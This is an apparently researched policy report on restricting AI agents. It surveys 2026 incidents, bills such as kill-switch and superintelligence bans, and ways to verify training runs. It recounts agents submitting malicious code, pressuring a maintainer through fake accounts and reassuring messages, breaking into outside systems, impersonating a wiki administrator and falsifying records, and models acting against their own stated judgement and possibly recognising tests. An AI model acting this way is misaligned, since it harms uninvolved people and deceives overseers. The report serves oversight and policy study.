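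XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst case. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then chose a public software project whose maintainer had no connection with the exercise, submitted malicious code to it, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. When an outsider examined the code and posted a warning, the agent sent reassuring messages and tried again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and the run ended only when the agent reached its text limit.

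The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and credits human vigilance. The software project requires a maintainer to approve any outsider's code before it is added, and this rule worked because the maintainer read the code.

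Errors by the institute contributed to the misbehavior. According to XenoSpectrum, some instructions prohibited the route to the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs that had this fault. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, either. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

In October, the institute published experiments that come close to comparing a tool with an agent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model receives, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on with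 the task while another program simulated the results of its actions.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. In every trial where it carried on with the task, it attacked, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most of the attacks, but 3 of 25 trials still included one.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they described the attack as harmful when asked. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Still, a person who had asked Mythos 5 for its judgement would usually have received a correct warning, while the same model acting alone went ahead. This supports keeping a person in charge better than the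 incident itself does. A person in charge would help less if they asked for a plan to finish the exercise, because the model might propose the attack.

Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its conduct. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic partly credits better training, while the institute can't rule out that newer models simply recognise tests. Newer models don't always behave better. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

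Anthropic's product rules could not have prevented the incident, because the institute ran the model in its own scaffold with the usual filters off. A rule on how the model was used could have prevented it, if the rule had required approval before the model sent any message or code to an outsider. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

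Both incidents occurred in tests of how dangerous agents are. A ban on agents would have allowed those tests if it exempted safety testing. Without an exemption, evaluators could not find out what a supposedly non-agentic model does once somebody runs it in a loop, which is what a regulator most needs to know. A workable exemption would have to set rules for how the tests are run, including isolation from the internet and real-time monitoring by a person.

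### Maven and the school in Minab

Some of the most serious harm linked to AI in 2026 involved a system that advised people. Maven, built by the software company Palantir, helps military staff find and choose targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

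Under Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, Maven was a tool if it only recommended the target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude played in this strike.

The cause is in dispute. Journalists citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not check what Maven displayed about the school, who approved the strike, or how long that person had to consider it.

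A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at the same time, so each may have had much longer, but the pace shows how an advisory system can put pressure on the people it advises. A tool-only rule would not have changed any of this. Rules for approving targets, such as a minimum review time or a requirement to confirm the age of the intelligence, might have helped. But officers working from the same outdated records without AI might have chosen the same building.

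### What the incident counts measure

In July 2026, the Loss of Control Observatory, which receives UK government funding, recorded more than 300 reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions. That was almost double June's number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

Whether this shows worsening behaviour depends on how the reports are collected. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an earlier analysis in March 2026. Its researchers collected more than 180,000 conversations and screenshots that users had shared on the social network X since October 2025, then filtered them for signs that an AI system had deceived someone or worked against instructions. They found nearly 700 cases, and the monthly number rose about fivefold over the period.

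This method finds misconduct that companies have not announced, but it counts only what users noticed and chose to post publicly. If twice as many people use agents, the number of posts can double even if the agents behave as before. News coverage can also prompt people to share experiences they would otherwise have ignored, and OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious incidents in late July. To estimate a rate, researchers would need the total number of tasks agents performed, which the companies hold.

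Incident counts also use different units. The AI Incident Database records the whole British case as one incident, *Incident 1633*, though the institute lists 19 actions in ten runs. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700.

Even the British figures don't give a usable rate of misbehaviour for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, but the filters were off, the task was a hard hacking one, and the instructions were sometimes faulty. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used.

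Companies can overlook incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while preparing files for METR. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

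Other incidents stay private for a time. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of these may be trivial. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such events systematically and investigate the worst. Systematic logging would at least make the numbers comparable.

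Investigators cannot tell from logs what would have happened without agents. The weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems existed before the attack, and a human intruder could have found them, so a ban on agents might have prevented this attack without preventing the next one.

### Amazon against Comet

Some organisations have already tried to keep agents off their property. The best-known dispute is over Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its agent can log in to an online shop with the user's account, compare products and buy them.

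Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, and the company wants to decide which of them may use customers' accounts. It does not forbid people to take advice from AI. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed in late 2024 to stop using agents to make purchases in its shop. In August 2025, Amazon found the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser making purchases there while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within a day Perplexity released an update that got past it.

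Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under laws against computer intrusion. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same right to shop as the customer, and that Amazon mainly wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon. The judge found it likely that Amazon could refuse the agent entry even when the customer had given it permission. An appeals court suspended the order later that month while it considered Perplexity's challenge.

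Amazon had engineers to detect the agent and lawyers to pursue an identifiable company. A small shop has neither, and it could not sue thousands of people running private scaffolds. It might not even know that an agent had visited, because few of the leading agents carry labels that a website can verify.

### Exclusion files

Most websites can post a cheaper notice. An exclusion file, named robots.txt, lists the automated visitors that should stay away and the pages they should avoid. A shop could publish this:

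```
User-agent: ExampleShoppingAgent
Disallow: /checkout/
```

A program that uses that name and follows the convention will not open the checkout pages. The file has no effect on a program that never reads it or that uses a different name.

Developers also disagree about which programs the convention covers. Website owners adopted it in the 1990s for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines. Some AI companies argue that an agent opening one page at a user's request is more like a browser, and browsers ignore the file.

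In August 2025, Cloudflare, which provides security services to websites, tested how Perplexity treated such notices. It created new websites, barred all automated visitors from them and asked Perplexity's search service about their contents. The service gave detailed answers. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was using disguised crawlers, removed it from its list of approved bots and began blocking the crawlers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken users' requests for crawling and had attributed another company's traffic to Perplexity.

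The test detected a program that only read pages. A file that excludes such programs also blocks a non-agentic chatbot that needs recent information, so it separates tools from agents poorly. A shop that wanted to let agents read its pages but not make purchases would do better to require a new confirmation from the customer's phone at checkout, provided the agent can't access the phone.

### Bans on OpenClaw at work

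Employers have more control over agents than websites do, because they own the computers. The open-source agent OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and can work with the user's files, email and other accounts. In February 2026, Wired reported that a manager at Meta had told staff to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The South Korean technology companies Kakao, Naver and Karrot also restricted it. The companies were more worried about leaked data and strangers' messages redirecting the agent than about the agent having its own aims.

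Valere, one of the companies in Wired's report, learned of OpenClaw when an employee recommended it in an internal chat, and its president banned it immediately. About a week later, the company relaxed the ban to let its research team try the program on an old computer, cut off from company systems, and look for ways to make it safer.

In March, Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to Bloomberg. Some told employees to report copies they had already installed. An employer can also scan its own machines for the program, but neither method reliably finds a copy on a private laptop that has the password to a work account. Meanwhile, some local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw.

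A model developer can discourage the use of such a program without owning it. In April, Anthropic stopped letting customers run OpenClaw on their flat-rate Claude subscriptions, citing the load on its systems. Customers could pay for each request instead, or connect OpenClaw to another company's model.

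## Laws, bills and proposals that would restrict agents

Amazon can fight to keep Comet out of its shop, and Meta can keep OpenClaw off its laptops, but neither can stop people from running agents elsewhere, as a law could. Several researchers have proposed rules that would limit agency. Most of the bills that legislators had put forward by December 2026 would instead limit how capable an AI system may be or whether it may improve itself, or set duties for the companies behind it.

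### Limits on agency itself

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to proposing a ban on agents. It proposes that governments forbid developers to build long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, and that they control the resources for building them. Its co-authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell.

In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, Michael Cohen said he would legally define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. To judge capability, he suggested that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate how much computation and what kind of training would produce them. He was unsure where to set the computation limit, but mentioned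 somewhere in the 10²⁰s or perhaps the 10³⁰s of operations.

Cohen wants a ban rather than a safety test because he thinks no test of such agents would be valid. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from his research centre, CHAI, explains that an inspector would have to find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it the opportunity. The inspector could fake the opportunity, but a capable enough agent would recognise the fake and behave well. Inspectors would learn nothing about that agent from years of successful tests on weaker ones. Awareness of being tested may already partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked anyone in the replays of the British incident.

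Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, because even a perfect imitation of a person would be no better at choosing actions than a person is. Current chatbots would not qualify, since developers also train them on human ratings. He described them as reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". But Cohen accepts that someone might retrain an imitator to pursue a goal and unlock superhuman abilities, and Bengio doubts that imitating people is safe even without retraining.

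The definition also allows agents that plan only for the short term. In one of Cohen's designs, an agent works with a person in a sealed room, and only what happens before the door opens affects its reward. It would have no incentive to influence the outside world, because its reward is already settled when the person leaves with its advice. Cohen admits this would be inconvenient for some uses. For example, a booking agent could not check a fare that changes every few minutes.

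Osogami would permit capable agents but make them stop after a set number of actions. A developer or deployer would give the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, the number it may take before a person steps in, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The count could exclude internal reasoning and include only steps with outside effects, such as calls to other software. If the regulator wanted a month of evidence before allowing each additional action, raising the limit from 10 to 100 would take seven and a half years. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but probably few companies would wait that long.

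Teams of agents complicate the count. If one agent passes its results to another, Osogami would count their actions together, so 700 agents that took 50 actions each would reach 35,000. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, and OpenAI's agents cooperated in July 2026 without OpenAI intending it. Osogami also suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. METR found agents falsifying their records, so it would be safer for separate software to keep the count.

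In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much control people hand over, from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to models that write and run new code by themselves. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level and that developers should stop short of the highest one. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The paper is an appeal to developers and does not set out a law with penalties.

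### Agency combined with other properties

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would apply its strictest rules only to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Those rules would not cover a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, or a limited personal assistant, which may be autonomous and general but is weak.

His first measure would require developers to report a model's total computation if it exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and its running speed if that exceeds 10¹⁸ operations per second. Governments would then cap the total at 10²⁷ operations, counting both training and use, and the speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. A system running at the maximum speed would reach the cap on total computation in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

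These caps limit a system's capability, however it is used. The next measure, liability, takes agency into account. Anyone who builds or runs a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could claim the full loss from any responsible company, leaving the companies to divide the cost among themselves. If an agent wiped a hospital's appointment system and caused $2 million of damage, the hospital could claim the full amount from the model developer, even if the fault was in another company's scaffold. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that people can reliably control it.

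Liability gives companies a financial reason to keep their systems passive without banning agents. It suits harms that a court can value in money, but works badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. Aguirre accepts this and would add court orders to halt dangerous work, personal criminal liability in some cases, and licensing. He would also require developers of the most capable systems to guarantee safety and control before starting development.

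The caps would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for general AI, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations what had taken nearly 10²⁹. Governments would have to keep lowering the caps, which would then affect more and more ordinary computers.

### Bills on capability and self-improvement

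In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and they revised their definition of it within three weeks. Their summary from early September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as any system that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this would have banned the leading chatbots. The later bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

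A second part of the definition comes closer to describing agency, because it covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. But a system that outperformed people in most domains would be illegal even if it only answered questions.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the official summary defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. A common estimate, which Osogami uses, is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

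```
6 * (405 * 10^9) * (15 * 10^12)  =  3.6 * 10^25
```

A model that anyone could download in 2024 is therefore more than three times over the limit. Any version of LawZero's Predictor that took as much computation to train would also exceed it, although its designers want the Predictor to be the safe alternative to agents. The pause would not cover an agent built on a small model.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. The deception criterion is very broad and might cover a chatbot that flatters its users, depending on how the department interpreted the word.

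Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act mainly addresses self-improvement. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, reports that it would ban models that repeatedly improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license the training and release of their models and receive reports from independent auditors stationed in every leading laboratory.

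Under Khanna's bill, an auditor at OpenAI might have seen the agents' first messages two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would also make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, logging or containment, so it would need an exception for safety tests like the British one, which deliberately ran without the usual filters.

The meaning of self-improvement is less clear. If a coding agent writes part of the training program for its successor and an engineer approves the change, this could count as the model improving itself or as the engineer using a tool. Developers increasingly work this way, so the ban could affect a few experiments or much of their research, depending on the definition.

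Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that the United Kingdom also has a bill against superintelligence. None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Khanna was still preparing to introduce his bill at the end of September, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

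### Rules on conduct

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, defines an AI system as one that operates "with varying levels of autonomy", so chatbots and agents both qualify. Many of its stricter duties depend on what people use a system for. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a manager makes every decision, while an agent that rewrites a hobbyist's website usually is not.

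The Act places further duties, such as assessing risks, on the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the Sanders and Casar bill. The European Commission can also add models below this threshold, and the factors it may consider include autonomy and access to software tools. A high degree of agency can therefore bring a model more duties, but the Act does not ban a model for being agentic.

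Developers of these models must also report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that uncertainty about which incidents count is leading to underreporting. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists outcomes such as death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent breaking into a company and taking a little data may not count, even though regulators could learn a great deal about the model from the attempt. These developers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their duties.

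In the United States, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and that developers would have to report incidents. A kill switch helps only if someone knows that a system needs to be stopped. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time, but it did not know that they were the attackers. A developer also could not switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

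Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would set rules for agents but would not restrict how much they do. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, the draft from June 2026 would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act as fiduciaries, putting the user's interests first. The initials stand for "Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer", which suggests the bill is partly meant to help agents get past gatekeepers such as large online platforms. If so, it could strengthen Perplexity's position against Amazon.

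China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images and other content to the public. They mostly concern content, data and security reviews, and don't distinguish systems that take actions from those that don't. The March 2026 warnings against OpenClaw came much closer to restricting agents, but only in the state sector.

### The measures compared

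| Measure and status | What it covers | Whom it binds | Main rule | How a breach would come to light, and the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on long-term planning agents (proposal, 2024) | Systems designed to plan over long horizons, above a capability threshold | Model developers | Do not build them | Mandatory reporting and control of key resources |
| Limits on consecutive actions (proposal, 2025) | Agents that act without a person | Developers or deployers | Stop at an approved number of actions | A running count; legal penalties |
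| No fully autonomous agents (proposal, 2025) | Systems that write and run their own code without human limits | Developers | Do not build them | No penalties proposed |
| *Keep the Future Human* (proposal, 2025) | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Those who build or host models | Computing caps, strict liability and licences | Computing reports and audits; lawsuits, court orders |
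| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill, September 2026) | Systems that outperform people or could disempower humanity | Any person or organisation | Permanent ban, and a pause above 10²⁵ operations | Federal monitoring; up to 20 years in prison, "corporate death penalty" |
| Human Control Over AI Act (announced September 2026) | Models that improve themselves or alter their own controls | Leading laboratories and their staff | Ban until an agency approves; licences | Auditors inside laboratories; criminal penalties |
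| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill, July 2026) | The most powerful AI systems | Developers | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Incident reports; government shutdown orders |
| AI AGENT Act (US draft, June 2026) | Agents that act for consumers | Companies that provide agents | Act in the user's interests | A federal registry |
| EU AI Act (law, with some duties phased in) | AI systems of any autonomy, with stricter duties for risky uses and capable models | Developers, providers and deployers | Assess risks, document, report | Incident reports and official requests; fines |

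Only the first three would restrict agency itself, and the first would do so only above a certain level of capability. Aguirre's liability rules depend partly on agency. None of the bills would require AI systems to remain tools, nor does the EU Act.

The difference shows up when comparing a chatbot that can search the web with a coding agent that works alone for an hour, editing a company's software and running tests. Suppose both use the same leading model, which took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

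| Measure | What it restricts | Chatbot with web search | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on long-term planning agents | Agency and capability | Depends on how the developer trained the shared model | Same as the chatbot |
| Limits on consecutive actions | Agency | Legal, with a few searches per answer | Must stop for a person at the limit |
| No fully autonomous agents | Agency | Acceptable | Probably not acceptable, unless people limit what it can run |
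| *Keep the Future Human* | Capability, and agency in combination | Legal under the caps, probably with ordinary liability | Legal under the caps, probably with strict liability |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability | No new model of this size during the pause | Same as the chatbot |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Self-improvement | Legal with a licence | Legal with a licence, unless it improves its own model |
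| AI Kill Switch Act | Conduct | Developer must be able to shut it down | Same as the chatbot |
| AI AGENT Act | Conduct | Probably not an agent | Covered if it acts for a consumer |
| EU AI Act | Conduct | Duties on the model's developer | Same as the chatbot |

The measures that treat the chatbot and the agent differently mostly depend on the scaffold, so they have to reach product builders and deployers, including people who write their own scaffolds. The others can work through a handful of model developers, but most of them would not favour the chatbot over the agent. The exception is the ban on long-term planning agents, which binds only model developers but still targets agency, because it depends on how they design and train the model. It would work best if developers kept separate models for answering questions and for long tasks, but they now usually sell one model for both.

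### Banning too much

Cohen concedes that his rule would catch some harmless systems. He told the Center for AI Policy in an interview that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to tell them apart from the dangerous ones. He expects research to narrow the ban over time but does not think governments can wait for that research. He also said that many academics dismiss the danger as speculation without finding fault in the argument. That dismissal is harder to defend now that agents have broken into real companies, though those agents were nowhere near taking over the world's infrastructure, the threat his ban addresses.

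Whether a restriction gives up too much depends on where its threshold lies. A ban that began just above today's models would give up only future products. Limiting every agent to ten actions would badly damage AI programming, the market where agents have proved most useful, even though most coding agents could not cause the catastrophe the limit is meant to prevent. Osogami's proposal to set a different limit for each type of agent would reduce this problem, but the regulator would have to classify hundreds of products.

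Casar told reporters that his bill with Sanders would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. But the pause depends on the amount of computation, so it would stop developers from training a large new model whether it was meant for medical research or for running agents. A restriction on agency would allow the medical model if it only answered questions.

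Polls show support for limits on very capable AI, but pollsters seldom ask about agents. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for such limits, and the figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. The result is evidence of support for something like the Sanders and Casar bill, but only weak evidence of support for a tool-only rule, since someone could oppose superintelligence and still want an agent to book their flights. American workers, after all, were positive about handing over nearly half of their own tasks.

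### Losing ground to rivals

The most common political objection is that a country restricting its own developers will fall behind. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China. According to Cappelletti, one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China could continue while America slows down. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

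This objection is weaker against some measures than others. A rule that made American shopping agents wait for approval would cost their makers some sales, but it would not give China a military advantage. Foreign companies would have to follow the same rule to sell to Americans. If the United States banned training the most capable models, however, a rival could still train one at home and use it without selling anything in the United States. Governments will therefore be most reluctant to give up these models alone, although they are the ones most worth restricting on safety grounds.

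Sanders answers that the two countries can negotiate, as Reagan and Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. His bill would make international agreements official American policy, but the domestic pause would start at once, without waiting for China. Cohen also suggests treaties, along with limits on AI hardware exports to countries unlikely to agree. Aguirre thinks China and the United States must first each decide, for whatever reason, not to build superintelligence, and then make an agreement with strong verification and enforcement. A government that had already made this decision would give up little by signing, if it could be sure its rival would comply. Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" on the day Sanders and Casar published their bill, while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington.

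## Studies of verification and the record of earlier bans

The inspections Khanna called for would be useful only if inspectors could tell a permitted AI system from a forbidden one. Verification means outsiders check whether a developer or a state is following a rule. Most research on it concerns training large models, which takes thousands of expensive chips in buildings that are hard to hide. A restriction on agents would also need checks on how models are released, how people access them through developers' servers, and what people do with them. Researchers have studied these checks much less.

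### Checking a training run after the fact

Much of the later work builds on the design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model. Governments would register every specialised AI chip when it leaves the factory, which is feasible because very few companies make them. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a short fingerprint of that copy. Inspectors could not learn anything about the model from the fingerprint, but they could use it later to confirm that a copy is genuine.

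The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript that explains each one. They would check that the training described in the transcript produces the recorded model, without seeing the developer's secrets. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

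Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year, enough for a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one copy from the past 30 days. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need:

```
chance that one inspected chip exposes the run  =  0.0403 * 0.95  =  0.038
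inspections needed  =  ln(1 - 0.90) / ln(1 - 0.038)  =  about 60
```

Inspectors could easily carry out sixty inspections a year. But a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would need only ten of the 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have to check about 24,300 to have the same chance of finding it. For runs of about 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could cover a world with ten million chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

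The design left several problems unsolved. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The software also could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Looking for what nobody declared

A developer can break a rule in a run it has declared, or it can hide the run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into four tasks: checking that declarations are true, checking that the declared activity is legal, finding undeclared work in known data centres, and finding hidden data centres. A well-informed cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of three kinds but only 20% of the fourth, the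 cheat's chance of being caught is about 20%.

To avoid such gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Governments could start on those three fairly soon, but how well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. The technical layers probably won't stop a determined state until researchers solve many problems.

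Developers also fear that inspectors will steal their models. To guard against this, inspectors could run their tests on a sealed computer that both sides trust and that reports only "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic on a small scale.

### What power use gives away

In 2026, three studies tested whether outsiders can recognise AI training from the electricity it uses. During training, a chip repeatedly processes data and then adjusts the network, and the adjustment leaves a pattern in the chip's power use that answering questions does not. In a large run, thousands of chips go through this cycle together, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with it.

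*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that chips already report, such as temperature and power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a probe clamped around the power cables of a single chip, which avoids having to trust the operator's software. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter for a whole data centre.

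| Study | Ordinary training | Training that the operator tries to disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three disguises. For the fourth, 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs caught | At least 87% of runs caught within a day, against the best disguise |

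The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by between 28% and 69%. The best disguise in the simulated data centre roughly doubled to quadrupled the computation needed, judging by small-scale trials. A company in a close race might decide that cheating isn't worth the delay or the extra computation.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. Rahman and Tajdari's method wrongly flags about 3% of the chips that are not training. In a data centre with 10,000 chips used only to run trained models, one round of readings would produce about 300 false alarms. Inspectors could repeat the readings, but that would help only if the same non-training jobs didn't trigger the alarm every time.

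### Telling a predictor from an agent

All three methods detect training but not the kind of model it produces. If LawZero trained its Predictor and another company trained a booking agent, the methods would detect training in both cases. They could support a rule on quantity, such as a cap on computation, but not one that permits predictors and forbids agents.

Reinforcement learning makes even the simpler distinction, between training and use, harder to draw. A model trained this way spends much of its time producing attempts, which is the same computation as answering users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for rules, partly because developers now improve results by having models compute for longer when answering.

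Shavit's transcripts would reveal much more. One of the properties he lists as checkable is the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning. He even gives an example of a rule that would limit a model's abilities if it had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code. An inspector could use the same kind of record to confirm that a declared predictor had received none. Shavit did not test this, and three difficulties would remain:

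- Practice on mathematics problems and practice on booking flights both count as reinforcement learning. To separate them, an inspector would have to read the tasks and the programs that give the rewards.
- A model can pick up agent-like behaviour by imitating records of agents at work, with no reinforcement learning at all, so the inspector would have to examine the data too.
- Bengio and colleagues' training rule also forbids choosing between finished versions because of the effects of their answers. People make that choice in a meeting, and no chip records it.

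An interview or a whistleblower would be more useful than any sensor for detecting that last kind of violation. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check any rule that someone can write as a measurable property of models, data and code. They leave writing such rules to others, and for agents, most of the disagreement is about how to write them.

### After the model is finished

Before a model's release, outsiders can test it in several scaffolds. They can later use a fingerprint to confirm that customers receive the version they tested. For an open-weight model, testing before release is the last chance to check anything. Shavit points out that people can copy a finished model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Enforcing rules on that hardware would mean monitoring private computers, which he rejects as unethical.

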